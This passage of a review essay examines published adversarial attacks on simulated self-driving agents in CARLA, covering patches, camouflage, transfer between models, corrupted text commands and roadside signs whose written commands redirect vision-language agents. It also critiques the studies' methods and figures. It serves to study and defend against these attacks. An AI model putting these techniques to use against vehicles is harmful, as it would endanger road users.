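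The sampling may explain part of this. At 85 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 12 metres between frames taken half a second apart. Only one or two frames from each highway approach would fall between 10 and 25 metres, so LeapVAD could do well in that range and still have the worst overall result.

The two scenes also need different measures. At the crosswalk, a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 7 metres. Correct advice at 10 metres could still save the pedestrian, so the results at close range matter most. On the highway, at 85 kilometres per hour, the same car needs 56 metres to stop and crosses the "critical" range in about 0.6 seconds. A right turn is dangerous anywhere on the approach because the barrier runs alongside the road. OmniDrive therefore looks weakest at the crosswalk and LeapVAD on the highway.

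### Explanations that nobody has tested

Fernandez and colleagues attribute many of these differences to the way each agent connects vision to language. They suggest that cross-attention passes corrupted image features straight to Dolphins' language model, which would explain why Dolphins mentions pedestrians much less often. They credit LeapVAD's critical-object step with protecting it at the crosswalk, but suggest that the same step makes it more vulnerable on the highway.

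OmniDrive's projection is likewise used to explain two opposite results. The low overall rate is attributed to the projection acting as a bottleneck that limits the spread of corrupted information, while the high rate at close range is attributed to it being a fixed transformation that leaves the agent uniformly exposed. Because the explanation fits either outcome, developers can learn little from it about what to change.

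The three agents also have different encoders, language models, training data and output formats. Fernandez and colleagues did not run a direct test, such as replacing OmniDrive's projection with cross-attention, retraining the agent on the same data and repeating the attack. They also did not test LeapVAD with its critical-object step removed.

The patches used on all three agents may have been optimised for Dolphins alone, since the method section describes scoring candidate patches by querying that model. If so, the success rates for OmniDrive and LeapVAD would understate their vulnerability to patches made for them. In the same group's transfer study, which used the same town, scenes and optimisation settings, a patch made for OmniDrive succeeded in 84.4 per cent of crosswalk frames, compared with 71.8 per cent here. But LeapVAD's highway rate was lower with its own patch, at 73.9 per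 cent compared with 81.7 per cent here, so using patches made for another model cannot explain every difference.

### A camouflaged car

In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked Dolphins with a texture covering the entire body of another car. They had white-box access and optimised the texture to make the features in Dolphins' encoder and projection layers differ as much as possible from those produced by the same car in its ordinary paint. They did not try to make Dolphins output a particular sentence.

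The attack succeeded in 78 per cent of planning tests, 56 per cent of prediction tests and 28 per cent of perception tests. As in the patch study, the attack corrupted driving advice more easily than descriptions of the scene. These rates are not directly comparable with the 73.1 per cent for Dolphins at the crosswalk, because Kong and colleagues sought any error, whereas the patch had to produce one specific unsafe action.

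Their study also tested a random texture, a comparison missing from the patch study. The random texture succeeded in none of the tests, so the optimised pattern caused the errors. Yet the random texture changed Dolphins' wording considerably. The average of three word-overlap scores, which is 1 for identical texts, fell to 0.60. A model can evidently rephrase its answer without making a mistake that matters. This weakens Fernandez and colleagues' interpretation of low word overlap as evidence of corrupted scene understanding.

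The camouflage may work less well on a real road than in the tests. Its success rate fell from 78 per cent at a distance of 5 metres to 56 per cent at 10 metres. The test cameras pointed down at the car at angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, and the attack was weakest at the smallest angle. A camera behind a windscreen points almost horizontally at a car 10 metres ahead.

Kong and colleagues write in their abstract that the texture generalises across model architectures, but they attack only Dolphins in their experiments. In their conclusion, they write that the attack still works mainly in white-box settings, and they leave better transfer to future work.

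### When one patch works on several agents

An attack strategy can work on many agents even if no single patch does. Wong and colleagues stopped TCP, NEAT and Rails with the same method, but they optimised a separate patch for each. An attacker who does this has to know which agent will drive past. A patch that transfers between agents is a greater threat, because one poster could affect cars from several manufacturers.

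In the transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues made a patch for each of the three VLM agents and showed it unchanged to the other two. They define the transfer rate from source agent i to target agent j as

T = (success of i's patch on j) / (success of i's patch on i)

The patch made for OmniDrive succeeded in 84.4 per cent of crosswalk frames on OmniDrive and 61.7 per cent on Dolphins, so its transfer rate was 73 per cent (61.7 / 84.4).

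The table gives the success rates as percentages of frames, for the crosswalk first and the highway second.

| Patch made for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 62.1 / 65.4 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2 | 84.4 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 74.3 | 71.7 / 73.9 |

Fernandez and colleagues report transfer rates of 73 to 91 per cent, averaging 81.5 per cent at the crosswalk and 83.3 per cent on the highway. They also give a second set of frame success rates for the crosswalk, roughly 5 to 9 percentage points higher, but do not explain the difference.

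One of the crosswalk transfer rates does not follow from the paper's formula. The patch made for LeapVAD succeeded in 72.1 per cent of frames on OmniDrive and 71.7 per cent on LeapVAD, which gives a transfer rate of 1.01. The paper reports 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4 per cent instead. The highway rate has the same discrepancy, with 1.01 from the formula and 0.87 in the paper. The patch therefore worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD in both situations.

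This correction changes two of the paper's conclusions. Fernandez and colleagues rank Dolphins as the most exposed to transferred patches at the crosswalk, with an average incoming rate of 0.82 against 0.81 for OmniDrive. With the corrected value, OmniDrive's average rises to 0.89, which makes it the most exposed.

The paper also argues that image encoders explain the pattern, because Dolphins and LeapVAD both have CLIP-based encoders and attacks transfer well between them. With the printed values, the average transfer rate between these two is 0.86, compared with 0.83 between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. The corrected average for LeapVAD and OmniDrive is 0.91, so attacks transfer best between two agents that the paper places in different encoder groups. Shared encoders could still make attacks transfer, but these results are not evidence that they do.

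The paper also attributes 76.8 to 81.5 per cent of each agent's vulnerability to its encoder, but gives no method for measuring this. Kong and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea that an attack can succeed by targeting only the components that process images. Their camouflage achieved an average success rate of 38 per cent when they optimised it against Dolphins' encoder alone and 42 per cent against the projection alone. But the projection processes the encoder's output, so this test cannot separate the encoder's vulnerability from the projection's either.

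Another weakness is the transfer rate itself, which falls when a patch works very well on its own agent, even if it does just as much damage to other agents. OmniDrive's patches have the lowest average transfer rate at the crosswalk, 0.77, but they fooled the other agents in 65 per cent of frames. Dolphins' patches have a higher rate, 0.79, but fooled the others in only 60 per cent. The plain success rates are more useful for judging how dangerous an unfamiliar poster is.

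The transfer rates are high in every case, but the lack of a random-noise patch for comparison matters even more here. If a random panel alone caused unsafe advice in, for example, 40 per cent of frames, it would appear to transfer perfectly between all three agents. The attacker also used the same target sentence and the same panel for every patch, which makes transfer easier than if the attacker had to guess the scene.

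Fernandez and colleagues also optimised one patch against all three agents together. It succeeded in 64.3 per cent of frames on Dolphins, 69.8 per cent on OmniDrive and 63.5 per cent on LeapVAD. If these are crosswalk results, as seems likely from the figures beside them, the patch optimised against LeapVAD alone did better on all three agents. The joint patch does not test transfer to an unknown agent, because the researchers queried all three agents to make it.

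Combining the predictions of several agents helps only if the agents make different mistakes. It reduced the attacks' success rate by 8.3 to 15.2 percentage points, but the attacks still succeeded in 58 to 64 per cent of cases.

### SimLingo in a closed loop

Some newer agents, called vision-language-action agents, produce driving commands or a path from the same model that processes the language, so no separate component has to interpret the advice. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked one of these agents, SimLingo, on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA.

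They compared FGSM and PGD with four attacks designed to look more natural. Their own attack, AFM, encodes the camera image, alters the encoded version inside an image generator and decodes the result into a picture. It selects the change that most disturbs the features in SimLingo's image encoder, with extra weight on the road. DiffAttack also works inside an image generator, while PerC-AL and NCF alter colours. Except in the last column, the table gives averages over the ten routes.

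| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| AFM | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |

When it was not attacked, SimLingo drove all ten routes perfectly. The routes may have been easy for it, since *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists its overall driving score on Bench2Drive as 85.94. The perfect drives make it more likely that the attacks caused the failures, but Zeng and colleagues report no drives with random noise of similar strength.

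Every attack on SimLingo left the car stuck on at least half the routes, much as the patches of Wong and colleagues stopped all three of their agents. Unlike the steering patches on TCP and NEAT, the attacks on SimLingo also drove the car off the road. This comparison does not show that SimLingo is easier to steer, because its attacker could alter the whole image and Zeng and colleagues do not examine what SimLingo's controllers do with a false path.

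Open-loop tests, which use recorded images, can be misleading about an attack's strength. In the daytime open-loop tests, NCF was the weakest attack on SimLingo, with a success rate of 32 per cent compared with 95 per cent for PGD. In the closed loop, however, NCF kept the car from making progress on any of the ten routes. The open-loop tests counted only collisions, off-road events and large lane deviations as successes, so an attack that made the agent stand still would have counted as a failure.

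Zeng and colleagues injected an altered image once every ten frames and concluded that occasional interference is enough. They call this a "temporal persistence strategy", so it is unclear whether the frames in between were clean. AFM takes 6.7 seconds to compute one image, which is too slow for attacking a moving car. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing a few images in advance or printing the pattern as a patch, but tested neither.

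AFM requires the gradients of the target's image encoder, although they describe it as close to a black-box attack, saying that it requires only that the target contain a transformer, the type of network built around attention. Without those gradients, AFM succeeded far less often. By day, it succeeded on 87 per cent of SimLingo's recorded images. When they gave the images made for SimLingo to TransFuser, it succeeded on 13 per cent, and the other five attacks on 3 to 13 per cent. The same strategy had worked on TransFuser in 69 to 88 per cent of cases when they optimised it afresh.

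TransFuser's LiDAR, which the attacks did not touch, may have helped it against the transferred images. Images made for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 45 to 51 per cent of cases, but this may reflect SimLingo's trouble with pictures in another agent's format rather than strong transfer. The six rates are suspiciously similar, and NCF's images succeeded in 45 per cent of cases against SimLingo but in only 7 to 15 per cent against TransFuser itself. SimLingo's error rate on unaltered pictures from the same source would show whether the format was the cause.

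SimLingo's failures also provide little evidence about the role of language. All six attacks altered the camera image, and AFM targeted the encoder, which runs before the language model. An attack on TransFuser's image branch exploits much the same weakness.

### Does a wrong sentence move the car?

The patch studies count an attack as successful if the agent writes an unsafe sentence. This measures danger well only if the car follows the sentence. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path follows the text in ORION and Alpamayo, two vision-language-action agents that write their reasoning before they produce a path. They replaced the written reasoning with other text and kept all other inputs the same. As a check, they also replaced the reasoning with an exact copy of itself, and the path did not change.

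ORION reacted to the text but not to its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a normal drive. The text shortened the predicted path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order had almost the same effect. The single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. A text that told the car to accelerate made it brake more.

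Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, a false statement about a car ahead left it 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds, and one about a pedestrian left it 14.9 metres behind. The text had less influence when the camera showed something conspicuous. Nguyen and colleagues regard these distances as upper limits because Alpamayo had learned from real footage rather than CARLA images. An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, had not received the later training that rewards agreement between text and action, and it reacted only a third to a fifth as strongly in open-loop tests.

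The meaning of ORION's text had no effect on its movements, so an attacker who makes it write that the road is clear may achieve nothing. The same sentence could be dangerous in Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's text still matched its movements more consistently than Alpamayo's did, so agreement between text and movement is not enough to show that the text influences the driving.

The results for ORION also show why an agent's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it did not notice it. Without any attack, ORION mentioned a pedestrian in its lane in only 25 per cent of cases at distances of 10 to 20 metres, and in 100 per cent at less than 10 metres. It also described things that were not there in 60 to 72 per cent of cases in the pedestrian scenes. A study that counted such errors without measuring how often ORION makes them when it is not attacked would greatly overstate the attack's success.

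These agents can also be attacked through their written instructions. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text commands given to two versions of Alpamayo and left the camera images unchanged. They changed capital letters, scrambled words or added character errors like those a faulty speech interface might produce. In closed-loop simulation, they applied one random corruption at each step and did not search for the most harmful one.

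In up to 72 per cent of runs, the car strayed substantially further from the reference path than in an undisturbed drive. Collisions, off-road driving and wrong-lane events also increased. TCP and Rails cannot fail in this way because their route commands are not free text. Simple rules that clean up the text reduced the problem considerably.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the path. This seems to contradict the results for Alpamayo 1.5, but Nguyen and colleagues changed only the reasoning in that experiment, whereas a corrupted command can affect the path directly and leave the reasoning almost intact. A monitor that checks the reasoning for signs of trouble could therefore miss a dangerous change of path.

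### Signs that the agent can read

The clearest new weakness of agents built on vision-language models comes from their ability to read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tests an attack that places ordinary written commands in the scene. One target was DriveLM, a driving system that queries a vision-language model, here GPT-4o, with a chain of questions about the road. The attacker must be able to query the model beforehand but does not need access to its weights. A steering network such as Rails might react to a sign's colours, but it cannot read the words as a command.

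Showing the agent a sign with a command on it does not always work. In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, and DriveLM correctly decided to stop despite signs that read "Go Onward" and "Proceed". When Burbano and colleagues changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, DriveLM decided to go. They therefore optimise the sign's wording and appearance together. They do this over several images of the scene, so that one sign works from views the attacker has not seen.

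These signs succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of cases on DriveLM in simulation. In tests with a small real robotic vehicle, signs succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time. Both figures are best results, and the DriveLM figure measures the model's decisions rather than collisions. Burbano and colleagues also report average transfer between models of more than 70 per cent, and the attack worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. Transfer is easier to explain for these signs than for a noise pattern, because different models have learned to read the same words.

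*Dyslexify* (2025) found particular attention units in CLIP encoders that pass on written text in images. Switching these units off improved accuracy by up to 22 per cent on pictures with misleading words, and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1 per cent. Because only those units changed, the result shows that they cause much of the weakness. The patch studies lack a test of this kind. Switching the units off might also serve as a defence, but CLIP is only one part of an agent such as Dolphins, and a car whose encoder cannot read might also miss a sign that says the road ahead is closed.

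## Which manoeuvres and roads are easiest to attack?

Fernandez and colleagues' patches fooled VLM agents more often on a highway than at a crosswalk, but the two scenes also differed in speed, patch size and the action the attacker wanted. Measuring the effect of the manoeuvre itself requires attacking the same agent in the same way on different roads. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) did this by painting black lines on roads in CARLA. They concluded that right turns were by far the riskiest manoeuvre and that driving straight was fairly safe.

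An extended version of the study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, gives enough figures to check this ranking. Right turns did lead to the most collisions, but the manoeuvre with the most total infractions was different for each of the attacker's three objectives.

### Black lines in front of two early agents

Boloor and colleagues attacked two agents that came with CARLA 0.8.2, one trained to imitate human drivers and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Both turned the camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Later agents have superseded them.

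Boloor and colleagues attacked driving agents with black lines on the road, which look much like skid marks and would confuse few human drivers. They could adjust the position and angle of a single line or a pair of parallel lines, and for pairs also the gap between the lines. They tested the attacks on a straight stretch, a 90-degree left bend and a 90-degree right bend, on both the large map used to train the agents and the smaller one used to test them. Each run lasted 6 to 10 seconds. They chose scenes in which the agents committed few infractions when there were no lines.

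The study ranked the outcomes by danger: entering the opposite lane, leaving the road, and colliding with something. Pairs of lines caused more serious infractions than single lines. The agent trained by reinforcement learning was easier to attack than the one trained by imitation learning, but it also drove worse in unfamiliar surroundings, so its weakness may not have been specific to attacks.

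Some patterns made both agents commit infractions. This is weaker evidence of transfer than if a patch optimised for one agent had also fooled another, because at this stage the researchers were testing a grid of simple lines rather than tailoring them to a network.

Grid search becomes impractical for more complex patterns. For two lines at independent angles, testing all 12,960 combinations on one road would have taken about 45 days. Boloor and colleagues therefore switched to Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose which pattern to try next. The search began with 400 random patterns and then selected 600 more. These experiments concentrated on the imitation-learned agent.

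### Three objectives and three rankings

The optimiser needs a number to maximise or minimise. Whether the car collides is a poor choice because most patterns cause no collision, and this measure doesn't show which of them came close to causing one. Boloor and colleagues tried three substitutes. Let θₜ and pₜ be the steering value and the car's position in frame t with lines on the road, and θ⁰ₜ and p⁰ₜ the same quantities in an undisturbed drive.

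Steering sum = Σ θₜ

Path deviation = √( Σ |pₜ − p⁰ₜ|² )

Steering difference = Σ |θₜ − θ⁰ₜ|

Negative steering values turn the car left. The attacker minimised the steering sum on the straight road and the right bend to push the car left, and maximised it on the left bend to push the car right. The other two objectives reward change in any direction.

The table gives outcomes as percentages of 600 runs. The column for any infraction is 100 minus the published percentage of safe runs. The other columns overlap because a car can cross the opposite lane, leave the road and hit something in the same run.

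| Objective | Manoeuvre | Any infraction | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | Left | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering sum | Straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering sum | Right | 27.8 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Path deviation | Left | 35.4 | 35.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Path deviation | Straight | 76.2 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Path deviation | Right | 42.8 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
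| Steering difference | Left | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering difference | Straight | 77.3 | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Steering difference | Right | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

Right turns had the most collisions under all three objectives. No left-turn run ended in a collision, and the collision rate on the straight road never exceeded 7.5 per cent.

If any infraction counts, the ranking of manoeuvres depends on the attack's objective. Left turns were the most vulnerable under the steering sum. Right turns were the most vulnerable under the steering difference, but only by 0.2 percentage points, or about one run. The straight road was the most vulnerable under path deviation, with only 23.8 per cent of runs staying safe, compared with 57.2 per cent on right turns and 64.6 per cent on left turns.

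On the straight road, the infraction rate depended heavily on the attack's objective. With the same agent and the same kind of lines, it was 1 per cent under the steering sum and 77.3 per cent under the steering difference.

These rates also do not measure how likely a randomly painted line is to cause an infraction. Once the optimiser finds a pattern that works, it tries many similar ones, so a single weakness can produce hundreds of successful runs. A low rate can mean that the agent is robust or that the optimiser was set to search for the wrong thing.

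### How an objective can miss a successful attack

The steering sum fails when the agent recovers from a swerve. Suppose the lines make a car on a straight road steer at −0.2 for ten frames, and the car then steers at +0.2 for ten frames to get back. The steering sum is zero, the same as if the car had never left its lane. The steering difference is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so an optimiser can use it to detect the swerve.

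The imitation-learned agent was good at such recoveries because its developers had randomly shifted the car's starting position during training, which taught it to return to its lane. Boloor and colleagues found that successful and unsuccessful attacks on the straight road had nearly the same steering sum, which explains the 1 per cent. The car left its lane in most of the runs that used a better objective, despite the recovery training.

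Another weakness of path deviation is that it counts a change of speed as a deviation even if the car stays in its lane, because it compares the car's positions frame by frame. A car that drives 1 metre per second faster than usual is 5 metres ahead after five seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Boloor and colleagues noticed that some lines on the left bend made the car speed up. The optimiser may have converged on such patterns there, which would help explain why path deviation produced infractions in only 35.4 per cent of left-turn runs.

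### Lines that look like a kerb

Boloor and colleagues used network deconvolution to find out why right turns ended so badly. They traced the 200 strongest responses in one of the network's layers back to the parts of the image that caused them.

Without the attack lines, the network responded mainly to the double yellow line in the middle of the road and steered right (+0.58). With two attack lines painted on the road, it responded mainly to those and steered left (−0.18). The picture resembled one from an undisturbed left turn, in which the network responded to the kerb and steered left (−0.24). Boloor and colleagues therefore suggest that the network mistook the attack lines for a kerb and turned left to avoid it.

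This explanation also fits the left-turn results. CARLA's traffic drives on the right, so on a left bend the kerb is on the outside of the car's lane and the correct response is to turn left. A false kerb would make the car turn left too early or too sharply and enter the opposite lane. Entering the opposite lane was the only infraction on left turns, even when the attacker was trying to push the car to the right.

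If the lines had merely stopped the car from turning, left bends should have produced many off-road runs, but they produced none. A left bend has no other lane on the outside, so a car that went straight would leave the road almost as soon as it left its lane. On a right bend, it would cross the opposite lane first. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be travelling at 30 kilometres per hour in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, around a right bend with a radius of 20 metres. If it stopped turning, it would start to enter the opposite lane after about 6 metres (0.7 seconds) and reach the far edge of that lane after about 14 metres (1.7 seconds).

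The evidence for the kerb explanation is thin. It consists of one image from each of three situations, and a strong response to the lines does not prove that the network treated them as a kerb. Boloor and colleagues did not test whether suppressing those responses stopped the attack. Another test would be to repeat the experiment with an agent trained for left-hand traffic. If the explanation is correct, left turns should then be the dangerous ones.

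### The same agent on 40 stretches of road

In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) attacked CARLA's imitation-learned agent by painting up to five coloured rectangles on the road. They tested 16 straight stretches, 12 left turns and 12 right turns. Using several roads for each manoeuvre reduces the risk that one unusual bend distorts the comparison.

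Their method inserted the rectangles into recorded camera images and used the network's gradient to improve them. The method needed 61 simulator runs for each stretch of road, compared with 1,000 for Bayesian optimisation. They measured path deviation as the distance from each position to the nearest point on the other path, so a car that only changed its speed would score close to zero.

They also added up penalty points: 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. The table shows the averages for the gradient-based attack with five rectangles.

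| Manoeuvre | Path deviation | Penalty on empty roads | Penalty with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.93 | 3.00 | 4.86 |
| Left | 1.83 | 4.17 | 6.65 |
| Right | 1.36 | 7.00 | 9.04 |

Right turns had the highest average penalty for every number of rectangles and both search methods, with or without traffic. This makes the collision result of Boloor and colleagues much more credible, although the two studies shared an agent, a simulator and some researchers.

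Yet for five of the six kinds of pattern that Yang and colleagues tested with the gradient-based attack, the car strayed furthest from its path on left turns. A left turn into an empty opposite lane can produce a large deviation but only 2 penalty points, while a smaller deviation on a right turn can end in a collision with a fixed object.

Straight roads seemed safer partly because the attacks on them were weaker. With five rectangles and traffic, Bayesian optimisation achieved an average penalty of 1.69 on straight roads and 7.92 on right turns. The gradient-based method almost tripled the penalty on straight roads, to 4.86, but raised it only to 9.04 on right turns. An early test with a simple attack can therefore exaggerate the difference between manoeuvres.

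Yang and colleagues also found a way to counter the agent's ability to recover. They recorded extra drives in which they nudged the car to one side, and optimised the rectangles on those images as well. The pattern then continued to mislead the network after the car had begun to swerve. With five rectangles, the average penalty over all the manoeuvres rose from 4.17 to 6.65, while the path deviation rose only from 1.23 to 1.33. An attack can therefore become much more dangerous with little change in path deviation.

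### Do later agents have the same weak points?

Both of these studies attacked a network whose steering value went straight to the car. TCP, by contrast, has GPS-based rules that Wong and colleagues estimate block steering attacks in at least 30 per cent of Town 2. For an agent like this, the position of the next GPS target may matter more than whether the road bends left or right.

An agent that drives by waypoints also had trouble in bends. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) tested several attacks on the agent's input, repeating each configuration 30 times. Under HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, the waypoints constantly changed direction. The car still generally followed its route, but in bends it sometimes steered too little, left the road and crashed.

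Bends are harder for any agent because they require the right amount of steering at the right time. An attack that only weakens the steering can take the car out of its lane on a bend, but it has almost no effect on a straight road, where the correct steering value is close to zero. This is a reason to expect bends in general to be easier to attack, but it does not explain why right turns should be more vulnerable than left turns.

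### Sending the car down the wrong road

An attacker may want to change the car's route without causing a crash. Boloor and colleagues call this hijacking and tested it on the imitation-learned agent at a three-way junction. They gave the agent the command for the attacker's route and recorded its steering. They then restored the correct command and looked for lines that would make it steer the same way. They counted an attempt as successful only if the car took the attacker's route without any infraction.

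| Correct route | Attacker's route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight | 23.7% |
| Straight | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight | Left | 0% |

The success rates are low partly because a car that left its lane or hit something counted as a failed hijacking. The lines did cause such infractions, so the low rates are little evidence that junctions are safe.

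The route command also makes hijacking harder. The agent has a different output branch for each command, so a car told to turn right uses the branch that has learned to turn right. The attacker can change the image but not the command, so they must make this branch steer the car along another route.

It was easier to make a turning car go straight than to make a car that should go straight turn. To stop a turn, the lines only have to suppress the steering, whereas a new turn has to begin at the right point, follow the right curve and end in the correct lane. Left turns are especially hard because the car has to cross the opposite lane, which may be why hijacking to the left almost never worked. This result is compatible with the false-kerb explanation, which predicts a pull to the left, because a pull strong enough to cause a crash on a bend does not necessarily produce a clean turn at a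 junction.

### City streets and motorways

*Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (Huang, Ellis and Belguith, University of Bristol, 2025) compares types of road instead of turns. It tests attacks on the camera input in urban and motorway driving, using FGSM and SimBA, a black-box method that tries small random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

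Without an attack, 12 per cent of the urban runs and 3 per cent of the motorway runs ended in a collision. With either attack, more than 60 per cent of the urban runs and more than 95 per cent of the motorway runs did, so the motorway went from being the safer road to the more dangerous one.

Speed is an obvious explanation. If an attack delays braking by one second, a car travels 14 metres further at 50 kilometres per hour and 31 metres further at 110. But city streets and motorways also differ in traffic, lane layout and scenery. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to repeat the attack on the same road at several speeds.

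The attacks were also too slow for a moving car. Huang and colleagues assume that an autonomous vehicle has to process each image in less than 50 milliseconds. They found that even the fastest attack would need to run at least 60 times faster to meet this limit, which implies that it takes about three seconds or more per image. In three seconds, a car travels 25 metres at 30 km/h and 92 metres at 110 km/h, so the camera's view would have changed before the perturbation was ready.

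The collision rates could be so high because a simulator can pause while the attack is computed. They show what would happen if the attacker had a much faster method or computer. FGSM requires only one gradient per image, so some of the delay may come from the particular network and hardware. An attacker with a printed patch avoids this delay by doing all the computation beforehand.

### How long a roadside object stays in view

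A printed patch has a time limit of its own because it can influence the agent only while the camera can see it. If it becomes visible at distance d and the car travels at speed v, it stays in view for

t = d / v

The bus shelter panel that Fernandez and colleagues used becomes visible from about 30 metres away. For a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, the panel stays in view for about 3.6 seconds. At 85 kilometres per hour, it would be in view for about 1.3 seconds.

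An attacker can compensate for the higher speed with a larger patch. The billboard in the highway scene is visible from about 80 metres, so at 85 kilometres per hour it stays in view for 3.4 seconds, almost as long as the 3.6 seconds for the panel in the city. To stay in view for 3.6 seconds, it would have to be visible from 85 metres. Apparent width shrinks in proportion to distance, so a panel that is just visible at 30 metres would have to be about 2.8 times as wide to be visible at 85.

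A patch that hides an obstacle has to work only until the car is too close to stop, which is less than the full time the patch is in view. Suppose the obstacle is level with the panel and the car has the same stopping distances as in the earlier crosswalk and highway examples, 7 and 56 metres. In the city, the attacker has to keep the agent from braking for the first 23 of the 30 metres, or 2.8 seconds. On the highway, the attack has to work for the first 24 of the 80 metres, or about one second.

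The faster road is therefore a much easier target in this case, even though both objects stay in view for about the same time. However, the attack has to work early, while the billboard still looks small. An attack on the camera input avoids this problem because the perturbation covers the image at any distance. Motorways could therefore be especially dangerous under the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested, but less dangerous for an agent that passes a poster.

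### Room for error and other traffic

Higher speed also leaves the agent less time to correct a steering error. The car in the earlier example has 0.85 metres of free space on each side. If an attack turns it 5 degrees away from the lane direction, it crosses the lane boundary after 1.2 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour and 0.4 seconds at 85. A wider lane or a hard shoulder gives the agent more time, but if there is a barrier beside the lane, a small error causes a collision.

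An attack can succeed before a human driver has time to react. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested patches on the road surface against automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers the car along the middle of its lane. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real driving, the attack succeeded in more than 97 per cent of cases and took less than 0.91 seconds on average. The study puts an attentive driver's average reaction time at 2.5 seconds.

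Traffic makes leaving the lane more dangerous. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with five rectangles, it raised the average penalty by about 60 per cent on straight roads and left turns, but by 29 per cent on right turns. Cars that left the lane on a right turn often hit something even when the road was empty, while cars that entered the opposite lane elsewhere collided only if there was oncoming traffic. The left-turn runs in which Boloor and colleagues recorded no collisions might have ended in collisions on a busy road.

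Some of this increase could come from ordinary accidents, since driving in traffic is riskier even without painted rectangles. These accidents probably contributed little on straight roads. One set of Bayesian-optimised patterns led to an average penalty of only 0.97 on straight roads with traffic, so the agent's normal penalty was unlikely to be much higher.

The exact position of another vehicle can also determine whether an attack succeeds. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined cars that share what their sensors detect. The attacker falsified the shared data to make a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, this delayed braking in four of ten cases. The time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes) fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still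 travelling at 22 kilometres per hour when it was about 60 centimetres from the obstacle, with 0.1 seconds left before impact.

In the same study, an attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's own lane, so the car braked on a clear road. The danger of such a stop depends on the speed of the road and the traffic behind, as it does for the stops that patches caused in TCP, NEAT and Rails.

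## How much do weather, light and the step to real roads change the result?

Weather and light change how a road scene looks to a camera, so a patch that stops a car at noon may look different at dusk, in the shadow of a building or in the rain. Simulators make these changes easy to test, but few of the attack studies discussed so far report separate results for different conditions. *RobustE2E*, for example, attacked ST-P3 in three kinds of weather but averaged the results.

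### A patch that sunlight cannot change

Wong and colleagues' patch stopped TCP only because they had corrected it for colour, lighting and resolution. They varied its colour values by up to 10 per cent during optimisation and blurred it, because distant objects look blurred in images from a camera of limited resolution. A patch can evidently fail because it looks slightly different on the road than it did during optimisation. But Wong and colleagues made these changes together, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from correcting for lighting.

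They also removed the hardest part of the lighting problem. CARLA's simulated daylight bleached the colours of their patches. They considered modelling this effect, but instead set the patch's surface to "Unlit", so that it emits its own colours regardless of sunlight or shadow. The closest real equivalent would be an illuminated screen, but they assume the attacker prints the patch.

A printed patch reflects the light that falls on it. *Dirty Road Can Attack* gives about 111,000 lux (a unit of illumination) for bright sunlight and about 20,000 for shade under a clear sky. If a building's shadow covers half of a patch, the other half receives more than five times as much light. A camera can adjust its exposure to the overall brightness, but not to each half separately. With the usual conversion from light to pixels, pixel values in the sunny half would be about twice as high. The experiment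 only subjected the patch to variations of 10 per cent, so it does not show that the patch would stop TCP in sunlight or partial shade.

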